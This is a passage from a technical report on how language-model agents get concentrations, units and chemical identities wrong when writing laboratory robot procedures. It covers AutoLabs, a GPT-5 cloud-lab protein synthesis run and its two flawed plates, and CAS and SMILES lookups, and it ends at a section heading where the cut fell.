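### "Ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia"

Experiment 3 needed ammonia at 3, 9 and 12 M in a total of 1 mL, from a bottle of 28% ammonia in water. To find the volume, the agent first has to convert 28% to a molarity. PNNL's reference calculation takes the density as 0.896 g/mL:

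- One litre of the solution weighs 896 g.
- 28% of that is ammonia, which is 250.88 g.
- Dividing by ammonia's molar mass, 17.031 g/mol, gives 14.73 moles, so the solution is 14.73 M.

A density of 0.90 g/mL would give 14.8 M, a figure often used for this solution. At 14.73 M, the 3 M sample needs 3 × 1,000 ÷ 14.73 = 204 µL from the bottle.

AutoLabs had a calculator for converting a percentage concentration to molarity. Its only input was the chemical's name, and it used a language model to read the percentage from that name. The agent entered "ammonia" rather than "28% ammonia", so the calculator had no percentage to read and returned the wrong molarity.

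Panapitiya and colleagues don't give the number it returned. The possibilities below are illustrative, and they use the same density throughout.

| Percentage the calculator assumes | Calculated strength | Volume drawn for 3 M | Actual concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (correct) | 14.7 M | 204 µL | 3.0 M |
| 25% (another common strength) | 13.2 M | 228 µL | 3.4 M |
| 100% (pure ammonia) | 52.6 M | 57 µL | 0.84 M |

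In the last case, the planned series of 3, 9 and 12 M would actually be 0.84, 2.5 and 3.4 M. The strongest sample would be only slightly more concentrated than the weakest one the chemist wanted.

As with the copper sulfate, a better database wouldn't have helped. The missing fact was whether the bottle held a 28% solution or pure ammonia, and ammonia's molar mass is the same in either case.

Even a stated percentage can be ambiguous, because its conversion to molarity depends on whether it means weight per volume (w/v), volume per volume (v/v) or weight per weight (w/w), as UBC Okanagan's student guide *How to calculate percent solution* (2021) explains. AutoLabs' documentation describes the ammonia calculator as working in weight per volume, but the calculation multiplies by the density, which is the method for weight per weight. As weight per volume, 28% would mean 280 g per litre, or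 16.4 M. An agent using that figure would add 182 µL and get 2.7 M instead of 3 M, about 10% too little. In Experiment 2, the 1% was by volume.

The reference procedures also omit the concentration in places. In Experiments 4 and 5, the catalyst is a 0.5 M stock of sulfuric acid, but the steps list only "sulfuric acid". Concentrated sulfuric acid is about 18 M. If someone set up the robot from these steps and loaded the concentrated acid, the compound and volume would be correct, but the usual 100 µL in 2 mL would give 0.9 M, which is 36 times the target.

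### Units and densities

Panapitiya and colleagues also list unit errors among the recurring mistakes. An AutoLabs step gives the unit once, in the description, followed by a bare number for each vial. The agent must use milligrams for solids and microlitres for liquids, even if the user wrote something else. If it calculates 0.1 mL and doesn't convert it, the step reads 0.1 µL, a thousandth of the right volume. Unit conversion can also go wrong in ordinary software, as a nanolitre bug in the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo showed.

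Leaving out density causes smaller errors that are harder to spot. Chemists usually plan a reaction in moles, which convert to a mass, but a liquid handler needs a volume. In one of the trials with a person, AutoLabs at first left density out of the conversion to volume. The 0.75 mmol of 1-iodobutane in Experiment 3 weighs 138 mg but takes up only 85 µL because the liquid is much denser than water, so an agent that treated milligrams and microlitres as equal would add 62% too much. The same shortcut would add only about 4% too much benzaldehyde, whose density is close to that of water.

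### Reasoning models made the biggest difference

Every version of AutoLabs handled the simple naphthalene samples in Experiment 1, but results differed between models on the harder experiments. The team running entirely on o3-mini had an average nRMSE of about 0.03, against 0.09 for the mixed team. Panapitiya and colleagues report these as improvements of 83% and 48% over the GPT-4o team, which implies an nRMSE of roughly 0.17 for GPT-4o.

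The mixed team's results show that understanding the request at the start was not enough if another agent dropped a detail later. The team's reasoning model interpreted the request, so it had a good chance of understanding what the stocks were. GPT-4o then did the calculations and made errors in Experiments 3 to 5 because it passed the wrong inputs to the calculators, mixed up units or left calculations unfinished.

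A single agent improved nearly as much. Its average error fell by 75% with o3-mini, and in Experiment 4 the plain version's error fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Most of the gain therefore came from the model rather than from dividing the work among several agents.

The reasoning models often split the water for a vial into several additions, although they were instructed to use as few steps as possible. The o3-mini team therefore scored lower on steps than the mixed team, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.86. The extra steps waste robot time, but the vial can still end up with the right amount of water.

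### Self-checks

AutoLabs has two self-checks. The guided check goes through a fixed list of seven topics: efficiency, units, delays, plates, solvents, transfers and the format of each addition. The unguided check gives o3-mini the whole conversation, the instructions and the finished steps, asks it to find mistakes, and can repeat this up to five times.

The unguided check was better at correcting amounts than the guided check, which was better at correcting steps. The unguided check cut the nRMSE by 37% for the single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for every other arrangement, compared with the plain versions. The descriptions of the seven guided topics may help explain the difference, because they cover units and solvent volumes but not whether the agent accounted for the concentration of a stock solution.

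The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. The unguided check always used o3-mini, even when the rest of the system ran on GPT-4o, so some of its advantage comes from using a reasoning model, as Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge. Every version with a self-check also had the calculators, so the drop from the plain versions includes the effects of both.

The o3-mini team with calculators and the guided check had the lowest error of any version. An open-ended review by the same model apparently mattered less once every agent used a reasoning model.

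PNNL announced that AutoLabs had successfully turned the descriptions into robot steps "in every instance". The robot's software accepted the final version's files for Experiments 1 to 4 every time, with occasional problems in Experiment 5. This success rate doesn't show whether the concentrations are right, because a file specifying 1 µL of stock loads just as well as one specifying 100 µL.

### Calculators helped only when the inputs were right

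AutoLabs had four calculators written in Python, which should presumably reduce errors in amounts. They converted weight to volume, converted moles to volume, found the molarity of a percentage solution, and found the amounts of two chemicals needed for a given total molarity and ratio.

Panapitiya and colleagues compared versions of the agent with and without the calculators, leaving out the self-checks, and the results were mixed. The calculators reduced errors in Experiments 4 and 5, which both ask for an acid and an alcohol in a certain ratio at a total of 4 M. One of the four calculators is made for exactly this calculation, so the agent had little trouble choosing it and filling in the inputs. In Experiment 3, the calculators made the results worse because of the missing "28%".

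This comparison covers only the GPT-4o team, the single GPT-4o agent and the mixed team. Agents running entirely on o3-mini had the lowest errors in the study, though they seldom used the calculators and mostly did the arithmetic themselves. This is another reason to think that arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty.

Tools greatly improved results in the Crucible tests, but many of those tasks need heavy calculation, so the gains don't show that a calculator would correct a dilution error. Liu and colleagues also found that in the simulation tasks in Crucible, all 14 models made errors even in runs where every calculation finished properly.

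Making the percentage a separate, required input to the AutoLabs calculator would probably have prevented the ammonia error, because the agent would have received an error message if it left the percentage out. The agent could still enter the wrong percentage.

*OT-Mation* describes a program that calculates dilutions without a language model. Researchers fill in a spreadsheet, and fixed code works out how an Opentrons OT-2, a widely used liquid handler, should dilute each stock to its target concentration. Such code does the calculation the same way every time, but someone still has to enter the right stock concentration.

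### Earlier procedures didn't fix the amounts

Panapitiya and colleagues also tried retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. They gave the mixed team human-validated procedures from three similar experiments.

In the plain version of the team, the average F1 rose by 0.044 but the error in amounts (nRMSE) stayed about the same. In the version with calculators and guided checks, F1 fell by 0.024 and nRMSE rose by 0.028, a substantial increase for a version whose nRMSE averages 0.09.

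The suggested explanation is that retrieved text sometimes added irrelevant or conflicting information. This is especially plausible for amounts. If an old procedure shows that a reaction needs stirring, that probably applies to the new one too, but the old volumes are correct only for the stock solutions used then.

### Where do the molar masses come from?

The published AutoLabs paper is inconsistent about where the molecular weights come from. Its results section describes the table drawn from PubChem, but in its methods section a language model still supplies them, as in the preprint. The table may be a later addition that was never included in the methods section, or the test scores may come from the older design. PNNL has released the code, but it is unclear from the paper which design produced the scores.

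The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because a model that recalls molar masses can get an unusual compound wrong, and a correct table prevents that mistake. But both sections leave density to the language model, and for liquids an error in density changes the volume just as much as an error in molar mass. Neither the ethylene carbonate error nor the ammonia error depended on a wrong molar mass.

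### When the scoring accepts a different chemical

The scoring can't fully confirm that the agents in these tests had the right compound, which this account has assumed so far. The software matches each chemical to the closest name in the reference, even when the two names are up to five edits apart.

Many different chemicals have names that close together, including several in PNNL's own experiments.

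| Name in the reference | Different chemical | Edits apart |
|---|---|---|
| methanol | ethanol | 1 |
| 3-bromobut-1-ene | 3-bromobut-2-ene | 1 |
| 1-bromobutane | 1-iodobutane | 3 |
| 1-bromobutane | 1-chlorobutane | 4 |
| propylene carbonate | ethylene carbonate | 4 |

A substitution is easiest to miss when the right name doesn't appear in the agent's procedure. Methanol is the only alcohol in Experiment 1. If an agent wrote "ethanol" in every step, the software would match it to methanol, and with the right volumes the procedure would get a perfect score for steps and amounts. Experiment 4 uses both methanol and ethanol, so an agent that swapped them would normally be caught, because each name would match itself and the amounts would be wrong.

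The same rule treats "1% ethylene carbonate" and "ethylene carbonate" as the same chemical, since they are three edits apart. The match is useful here because the software can then compare the volumes and find the hundredfold error. But an agent that named a 5% stock instead of the 1% stock and copied the right volumes would lose no marks.

Panapitiya and colleagues report no substitutions of this kind, and there may have been none. A list of accepted synonyms, or a comparison of chemical structures, would allow for different names without accepting the wrong alcohol.

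### Newer models still struggle to work out volumes

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether newer models have the same problem. They asked five models from 2025 to write a robot protocol for qPCR, which copies a piece of DNA many times and measures the copies as they build up. Each model worked both alone and in a team of agents. One version of the prompt gave the volume of every reagent, while the other gave only the total volume, so the model had to work out how much of each reagent to use.

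| Model | Volumes given: team / alone | Volumes to calculate: team / alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | right / right | right / wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | right / right | wrong / wrong |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | right / right | wrong / wrong |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | right / right | wrong / right |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | wrong / right | wrong / right |

The volumes were right in nine of ten cases when the prompt supplied them, and in three of ten when the model had to calculate them. This fits the AutoLabs results, in which copying a volume was easy and errors arose when deriving it from a description. GPT-5 got the volumes right in a team but not alone, while the two Gemini models did the opposite, so these results don't show that either arrangement is clearly better.

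The sample is small, with one result for each combination on a single type of experiment. One of the nine successes was automatic, because Hsu and colleagues used GPT-5's own protocol as the reference once a biologist had approved it. The table also doesn't show how large the errors were. Still, the gap between nine and three is wide, and these models are considerably stronger than GPT-4o.

Results on written chemistry problems are consistent with this. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 350 quantitative problems from seven branches of chemistry and found that performance fell as the problems got harder. The models only had to answer questions, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a wrong answer would end up in a protocol.

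An agent can ask about details missing from a request or assume them, and assumptions were the main source of errors in *From Prompts to Protocols*, the study with three simulated laboratories. In one protocol, the agent assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing. If the balance already showed a few milligrams, every weight would be off by that amount, and any solution made from the solid would have the wrong concentration. The protocol would still pass a format check, since nothing in it was invalid.

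Some designers avoid the problem by keeping dilution away from the agent. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the steps of a biology protocol between a person and a robot. The person dilutes the reagents, standards and samples, and the robot starts with liquids that are ready to use. The language model then has fewer chances to get a dilution wrong, but the person can still make a mistake.

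### Correct sums can still give the wrong concentration

Even when a protocol specifies the right volumes, it can produce the wrong mixture if the agent chooses poor settings for the robot.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that planned a serial dilution of four dyes, in which each column of the plate should be half as strong as the one before. The agent left the pipette at its default height, at the very bottom of the well, and mixed each well five times without moving the tip up or down. Absorbance measurements from a plate reader showed that the concentration fell at each step by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 for the red, green and yellow dyes, and 1.6 to 1.8 for the blue, instead of the intended 2.

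Errors like this build up. Seven perfect twofold steps dilute a solution 128 times, but seven 1.45-fold steps dilute it only about 13 times. The last well would be almost ten times as concentrated as its label indicates, even though every volume in the protocol was correct.

After seeing the measurements, the agent revised the protocol with a person involved. Among other changes, it kept the tip 1.5 mm above the bottom of the well. The average dilution at each step improved to between 1.92 and 1.99. This correction was possible because dyes are easy to measure. The plate reader might not have detected a colourless reagent.

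Weighing has the same limit. Over ten trials, the robot in *AgentChemist* missed its target weight of salt by an average of 0.096 g. The salt went into 50 mL of water. At that volume, a 1 M solution needs 2.9 g of salt, so the error would be about 3%. A 0.1 M solution needs only 0.29 g, which raises the error to about 33%. The same robot could therefore be accurate enough for the first solution but not the second.

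## How often did wrong mixtures reach the robot in a large cloud-laboratory run?

In the largest published run, staff found serious mistakes in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, or 0.4%. This rate is low, but it excludes designs that software rejected beforehand and any mistakes that nobody noticed. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks carried out the run together, and Smith and colleagues described it in February 2026.

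### Six rounds of recipes

The aim was a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein without living cells. Ginkgo's staff broke open *E. coli* bacteria, kept the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and added DNA for the protein they wanted. The extract also needs salts, amino acids, a source of energy and nucleotides, which are the building blocks of RNA. GPT-5 chose these ingredients and their amounts. The protein glows green, so a plate reader could measure the yield.

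Each plate had 384 wells in 16 rows and 24 columns. The first three columns held protein standards, samples of known concentration used to calibrate the plate reader. Four copies of each of GPT-5's 78 mixtures took up 312 of the remaining wells, which left 24 for controls.

| Round | Plates | Distinct mixtures | What was new | How the team ranked valid designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results | Critique by a second language model |
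| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 | Critique by a second language model |
| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents | Critique by a second language model |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | A computer, internet access and more data | No ranking |
| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from Step 3 | No ranking |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of ranking designs | Experts' rubric for GPT-5's reasoning |

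The plates add up to 480. The mixtures add up to 28,008, but Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates for the whole project, which also accounts for the 36,000 mixtures mentioned earlier. The two flawed plates were among the 480, so the error rate should be calculated out of 480 plates.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. An agent that regularly requested nonsensical mixtures would probably not have achieved this, so the result is some evidence that most of the designs were sound. It provides little evidence about occasional errors, because a search through thousands of mixtures can succeed even if hundreds of them are wrong.

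### Who chose, who checked and who poured

People set the goal and the limits. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty says the two companies picked the problem together and decided which part to give to GPT-5. The model then filled in the details of each experiment.

Two Ginkgo employees wrote the robots' protocols, and four wrote the schema and the software that turned each valid design into a run. Five people prepared the stock solutions, and eight loaded and unloaded the machines and did the manual experiments. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 away from the protocols so that it would work on the biology instead of debugging robot code.

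This arrangement prevents several of the errors described earlier. For example, GPT-5 couldn't send the pipette to the wrong height because it didn't control the pipette. It could still choose a bad combination of ingredients or a wrong volume.

### What the schema checked

The team wrote its schema with Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether data fits a set of rules. It has three main parts:

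- `Plate` describes the whole experiment. It covers the size and layout of the plate, the reserved columns, and the number and position of the controls.
- `Sample` describes one reaction, and checks that the design includes the required number of copies.
- `ReagentList` gives the reagents in one sample and the volume of each. It checks that every reagent is in the inventory and that the volume is allowed.

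The volume limits follow from how the machines filled the wells. Every reaction was meant to total 20 µL: 2 µL of a base buffer containing salts and amino acids, 2 µL of DNA, 5 µL of cell extract, and 11 µL of ingredients that GPT-5 could vary. Using a concentrated base buffer left room for the 11 µL.

Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the public code for the project, includes an example with 17 ingredients. Three of them look like this:

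`"glucose": 150.0, "ribose": 1200.0, "nuclease_free_water": 600.0`

The 17 volumes have no units, but they add up to 11,000, so they must be in nanolitres (11,000 nL is 11 µL). The agent picks from fixed names such as `glucose` instead of writing a structure string, which rules out errors like the misplaced nitrogen in DMAP.

An agent could still pick the wrong name from the list. The example has separate entries for `kpo_monobasic_mix` and `kpo_dibasic_mix`, two blends of the same potassium phosphate salts in different proportions. Swapping them would leave the amount of phosphate unchanged but alter the acidity. Some of the best recipes use equal amounts of the two blends, so a swap there would have no effect. Two others use only the dibasic blend, so a swap could lower the yield. Checking the inventory wouldn't catch the error, because both names are valid.

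The example also mentions a `skip_validation` setting, which lets a single sample load without a full plate. This is convenient for a demonstration, but the setting needs to be off for a real run.

### The plate with too much liquid

In the first flawed plate, GPT-5 tried to change the required 2 µL of base buffer. This made room for other reagents, and the design still appeared to total 20 µL. But a machine had already put 2 µL of base buffer into every well, as it did for every plate, so the real total exceeded 20 µL.

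The table shows what would have happened if GPT-5 had set the buffer to zero and used all of the space. The volumes for the flawed plate are illustrative.

| Liquid | Normal plate | Flawed plate as designed | Flawed plate as mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base buffer | 2 µL | 0 µL | 2 µL |
| GPT-5's ingredients | 11 µL | 13 µL | 13 µL |
| DNA | 2 µL | 2 µL | 2 µL |
| Cell extract | 5 µL | 5 µL | 5 µL |
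| Total | 20 µL | 20 µL | 22 µL |

Everything in the design would end up about 9% too dilute. The unplanned buffer would matter more, since it contains 1.5 M potassium glutamate and would add about 136 mM of that salt to the well. The best recipes contain 273 to 313 mM in total, so the buffer could add nearly half a normal dose that the design didn't account for.

This mistake passed validation, evidently because the schema allowed designs to change the buffer volume. A check on the total would not have caught it, because the design's total was correct. Ginkgo's staff then updated the schema so the same mistake would fail validation.

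### The plate with only glucose and ribose

The second flaw was a bug in code that GPT-5 wrote. The code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, which would turn 1,200 nL of ribose into 0.0012 µL instead of 1.2 µL. As a result, each well on a plate contained only glucose and ribose.

Smith and colleagues don't explain why those two sugars remained when everything else disappeared. A uniform thousandfold error would have reduced the sugars too, so the bug must have interacted with some other part of the code.

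"Only glucose and ribose" presumably refers to the ingredients GPT-5 controlled, because the machines added base buffer, DNA and cell extract to every plate. The wells therefore had amino acids and some salts but no added nucleotides, so the extract couldn't make RNA and the plate produced no protein.

The design probably passed because it broke no rule. Both sugars were in the inventory, and designs had to be allowed to leave out ingredients because the goal was to find out which ones a cheaper recipe could do without. A rule that every mixture must contain all four nucleotides would have caught this plate, but it would also have rejected the $422 recipe, which replaces one of the nucleotides (GMP) with guanine, a cheaper precursor. Requiring at least one nucleotide or precursor would have stopped the bad plate and still allowed the $422 recipe. Smith and colleagues report no change to the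 schema after this flaw.

The bug probably dates from one of the last three rounds, because GPT-5 was first given a computer in Step 3. Yields also jumped in Step 3, after the team had provided better DNA, better cell extract and the paper describing the previous record. So the computer may well have been worth having, even though it introduced a new kind of error.

Staff discovered both flaws only after the robots had run the plates. The plate with missing nucleotides made no protein, which was an obvious clue, but the fluorescence check before incubation would not have caught the omission. It is less clear how staff noticed the overfilled wells, since a slightly overfilled well can still make protein.

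### Is the rate really below 1%?

Smith and colleagues say that "hallucinations were quite rare", at less than 1% of executed designs. "Hallucination" is a poor word for these two flaws, because GPT-5 didn't make up a reagent or a fact. In this report's terms, the first plate had the wrong amount of liquid and the second had missing components, so neither was a wrong-substance error.

Two flawed plates in 480 is a rate of 0.42%, but with so few events the underlying rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.05% to 1.5%). If the true rate were exactly 1%, there would be a 14% chance of finding two or fewer flawed plates in 480. The claim is therefore true of the plates that ran, but only probably true of GPT-5's underlying error rate in this setup.

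Even this interval may be too narrow, because it assumes that each plate is an independent trial. Once GPT-5 was writing code, one script could generate several plates, and a bug in it could spoil them all. It may have been luck that there was only one plate of sugars.

The count also covers only whole plates with "fundamental" flaws. If GPT-5 left the magnesium out of one mixture by mistake, the error would affect four of the 384 wells, and the plate would not count as fundamentally flawed.

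### The designs that never ran

Smith and colleagues do not report how many designs failed validation, which is the biggest gap in the record. In each round, the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some would not pass.

With twice as many designs as plates, GPT-5 would have produced about 960 designs for the 480 plates. At least 480 must have passed, so the schema rejected at most about half. It would have stopped 96 designs if it rejected 10%, or 384 if it rejected 40%, compared with the two flawed designs that got through. The published 0.4% would be the same whether the schema stopped many designs or very few.

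The rejection rate matters to other laboratories that want to use GPT-5 with looser checks, because a high rate would suggest that the model often needed the schema. But a rejected design didn't necessarily contain a reagent error. `Plate` and `Sample` could also reject a design for a misplaced control or for having only three copies of a mixture, so a useful report would break down the rejections by cause.

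OpenAI says the checks prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in writing but can't be carried out by a robot. A schema is good at catching these, but both flawed plates were experiments the robot could carry out.

Ranking may have removed more errors. In Steps 0 to 2, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticised each valid design. In Step 5, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. These four rounds account for 370 of the 480 plates, and the other 110, in Steps 3 and 4, relied on the schema alone. If designs with senseless mixtures scored lower, they were less likely to run. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the best recipes came from designs that the second model scored low as well as from ones it scored high.

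### Mistakes that look like results

Low yields were ordinary findings, so accidental omissions could be mistaken for deliberate tests. In Step 5, for example, mixtures with more than 25 mM potassium phosphate made almost no protein, but testing them was necessary to find the limit.

The results for HEPES, a buffer that keeps acidity steady, illustrate how a mistake could affect the conclusions. In Step 4, mixtures with no HEPES beyond what the base buffer supplied had a median yield of 0.057 g/L, compared with 0.177 g/L for those with 1,200 to 2,000 nL added. If GPT-5's code had accidentally left the added HEPES out of some mixtures, their low yields would have supported the finding that HEPES helps, and that conclusion would still be right. With a less familiar ingredient, an accidental omission could lead the model to attribute a low yield to the wrong cause.

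The four copies of each mixture don't solve this problem. They show whether the machines dispensed consistently, but all four follow the same design and use the same stocks, so they repeat any error in either. If the magnesium stock is at half strength, for example, all four wells are short of magnesium and their results still match.

In the first three rounds, GPT-5 had even less information, because the laboratory sent back only protein yields. From Step 3 onward, it also received control results, raw fluorescence readings, reagent lot numbers and a record of liquid-handling errors. With these, the model could in principle tell a poor recipe from a failed transfer. In the 242 plates before Step 3, a well that received too little liquid would have looked like one with a poor recipe.

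### When the design was right and the stock was not

The flawed-plate count covers GPT-5's designs, not the liquids that ended up in the wells. The early plates also had a wider problem than the two bad designs. In Step 0, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 40%. For a mixture averaging 0.10 g/L, a typical well might be 0.04 g/L above or below that average.

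Some of this variation came from the stock solutions. Some were too concentrated for the sound-based dispenser to transfer accurately. In others, part of the dissolved material precipitated, or turned back into solid, which left the remaining liquid weaker than labeled.

Ginkgo's staff tested the stocks by hand and changed several of them:

- They diluted the potassium glutamate, magnesium glutamate and DMSO (a solvent) so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately.
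- They switched to a maltodextrin, a starch-like energy source, with shorter chains, which was less likely to precipitate.
- They raised the tyrosine stock to pH 12, since this amino acid dissolves poorly in neutral water.

They also used a different dispenser setting for DMSO and for Brij-35, a detergent. After the improvements, the median variation within a plate was 17%, and 90% of the initially screened plates had variation below 30%.

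People found the cause of the symptom that GPT-5 had flagged. The model had no way to detect a white solid at the bottom of a source well, and it could easily have kept adjusting its recipes to account for differences that came from the stocks.

Changing a stock can introduce errors because GPT-5 worked from a list of stock concentrations. If staff halve the concentration of the magnesium glutamate stock and forget to update the list, every later design will deliver half the intended magnesium, and the schema will still accept it. Smith and colleagues report no such mistake, but the 0.4% wouldn't include one because the design itself would contain no error.

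A reformulated stock can also add something besides the named ingredient. A tyrosine stock at pH 12 is strongly alkaline, so adding more tyrosine also adds more alkali. This side effect is worth tracking because GPT-5 later concluded that controlling acidity was one of the cheapest ways to raise yields.

### How a new reagent got onto the list

GPT-5 could use only reagents in the inventory, but its notes after each round suggested others, with a reason and a range of concentrations to try. There were so many suggestions that the team asked the model to rank them. People then bought the ones that were commercially available and added them to the list for Step 2 or Step 3.

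GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new reagents. Several appear in the best recipes, including glucose, guanine, adenosine and potassium phosphate. It also proposed nucleoside monophosphates, a cheaper form of nucleotide, before anyone had shown it another laboratory's paper reporting the same substitution. Most of the enzymes it suggested weren't commercially available, so the team left them out.

This route makes a wrong-substance error less likely, because a person with a supplier's catalogue can catch an invented or unsuitable name before the substance reaches a well. It is also slow. The model couldn't add a reagent in the middle of a round, which was fine for a six-month project but would frustrate a chemist who needs something the same day.

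The person ordering from the catalogue also has to choose which form of a reagent to buy. GPT-5's ranked list includes "acetyl phosphate", but the mixtures used dilithium acetyl phosphate, a salt. As with the copper sulfate, weighing out the salt (about 152 g/mol) using the acid's molar mass (140 g/mol) would make the stock 8% too weak.

The top item on the list was polyphosphate, a chain of phosphate units, with 60 to 100 units per chain and an accompanying enzyme. The team tested sodium hexametaphosphate, a polyphosphate that usually has much shorter chains, and it didn't improve yields. If the team bought it as the nearest available match, the result applies to the substitute, and GPT-5's original suggestion remains untested.

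## Which lookups connect a name to the right substance and bottle?

An agent has to look up the name in a chemical database to identify the substance, then search the laboratory's inventory for a container of it. Databases are far more reliable than a language model's memory, but an agent that looks up the wrong name will get an accurate record of the wrong compound. A chemical database also can't show what is in a particular bottle.

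Ginkgo staff had matched names to substances and bottles before GPT-5 started work, because each name on GPT-5's list stood for a stock they had prepared. An agent that can choose from a supplier's catalogue or a cloud laboratory's full inventory has to do this matching itself.

### What does each identifier specify?

This table uses aspirin as an example.

| Identifier | For aspirin | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
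|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | aspirin | A compound, if the name has only one meaning | Often the salt or hydrate; purity; strength |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | How the atoms connect, and their arrangement in space if the writer includes it | Purity, strength |
| InChIKey | BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N | A structure, as a code that software calculates | Purity, strength |
| PubChem number | 2244 | One compound record in PubChem | Purity, strength |
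| CAS number | 50-78-2 | One entry in the CAS registry | Purity, strength |
| Supplier catalogue number | Depends on the supplier | One product, usually including its form and grade | The batch, and what has happened to it since delivery |
| Container barcode | Depends on the laboratory | One container | The contents, unless the laboratory's records are right |

A 27-character InChIKey is useful for comparing compounds, although nobody can read a structure from it. Ethanol can be written in SMILES as `CCO` or `OCC`, but both strings produce the same InChIKey, so a program can tell that they describe the same compound. A wrong character in a SMILES string can produce another real molecule, as it did with DMAP, whereas one in an InChIKey will almost always match nothing.

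Salts and hydrates often have separate records. *ChEmbed* (2025), a study of chemical search, gives the example of edoxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. PubChem lists edoxaban, its tosylate salt and the salt's monohydrate separately. The molar mass is about 548 g/mol for edoxaban and 738 g/mol for the hydrated salt, so using the wrong record would cause the same kind of error as with copper sulfate.

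CAS numbers also distinguish the two forms of copper sulfate. The anhydrous powder is 7758-98-7 and the pentahydrate is 7758-99-8. An agent that looked up the CAS number on the bottle instead of the name "copper sulfate" would have found the right molar mass.

### The CAS check digit

A CAS number has up to ten digits in three groups. According to CAS, which issues the numbers, the first group has two to seven digits, the second has two, and the third is a single check digit that helps show whether the number is valid.

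LIMSWiki's *CAS Registry Number* works through the calculation for water, 7732-18-5. Leaving out the check digit, start from the right and multiply the digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then add the results:

(8 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (7 × 5) + (7 × 6) = 105

The last digit of 105 is 5, which matches the check digit.

Suppose an agent writes 7732-13-5 by mistake. The sum is now 100, so the check digit should be 0, and software can reject the number. The calculation catches 56 of the 63 possible single-digit errors in water's number. It misses 7532-18-5, for example, because its sum is 95, which also ends in 5.

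The check digit protects well against typing errors, but a language model can also recall a valid number for another compound. Ethanol is 64-17-5 and methanol is 67-56-1. Their sums, 45 and 61, end in the matching check digits, so both numbers pass. The check therefore can't detect the error if an agent needs ethanol but writes methanol's number.

An invented CAS number has a one in ten chance of passing the check-digit test, and it could then belong to a real compound. CAS has registered more than 279 million substances, and LIMSWiki puts the maximum at a billion, so more than a quarter of the possible numbers are in use. Software therefore has to look up the number and compare the record with the compound the agent meant.

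### Two numbers for ammonia

Ammonia, a gas at room temperature, has the CAS number 7664-41-7, and its solution in water has the number 1336-21-6. Both numbers pass the check-digit test, with sums of 117 and 56.

Neither number gives a concentration, so a 10% solution and a 28% solution can both have the number 1336-21-6. AutoLabs could have used that number to tell that its bottle held a solution and not pure ammonia, but not to recover the lost "28%".

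Most solutions don't have their own CAS number, so suppliers usually list the number of the dissolved substance. Bottles of 0.5 M and concentrated sulfuric acid will normally both show 7664-93-9, so an agent that matches only the CAS number could choose either. The inventory needs a separate field for concentration, with its unit.

### How well do models remember structures?

In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to convert chemicals' common names into SMILES without tools. The models' accuracy ranged from 29.4% to 56.6%. Human experts, search engines and chemical drawing software are nearly perfect at this task.

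The test has only 50 questions, at most 30 of them on names and structures, although each model answered every question eight times. The same models did much better on questions about a compound's properties, with reasoning models getting about 90% right. A model can answer many questions about a compound correctly and still write the wrong structure for it, so a researcher who tests an agent with such questions may trust its SMILES string too much.

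Systematic names should be easier, because they spell out the structure. Aspirin's, for example, is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. *Chem-R* (2025) tested conversions in both directions.

| Model | Systematic name to SMILES | SMILES to systematic name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 1% |
| Chem-R-8B, trained for chemistry | 47% | 51% |
| STOUT, made only for converting names | 70% | 55% |

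The scoring in the last column is harsh because it accepted only exact matches, and many compounds have more than one acceptable systematic name. *SpecMol* (2025) avoids this problem by turning each name back into a structure before scoring it, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still got at most 6% right.

Rule-based software does far better. *NISPO* (2026) describes a free program that generates systematic names. When a second program, OPSIN, converted those names back into structures, the results matched the originals for 98.1% of 103 million PubChem molecules. This figure may be slightly high because the developers also used OPSIN to decide which names were correct while building NISPO.

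Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote NISPO using GPT-5.5. So language models can be very useful for naming molecules, but it makes more sense to have them write or run a program than name each molecule from memory.

These memory scores could already be out of date, since today's leading models are newer than any in the table and may do considerably better. Pistoia Alliance's *LSAIE Seminar Review 25Mar2026* (2026) reports that Nicholas Runcie of the University of Oxford told the seminar that language models could not read or write SMILES "until very recently".

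There seems to be no comparable test for CAS numbers. A model can work out a molecule's SMILES string atom by atom from its structure, but a CAS number contains no structural information, so the model has to recall it exactly or look it up.

### ChemCrow's lookup tools

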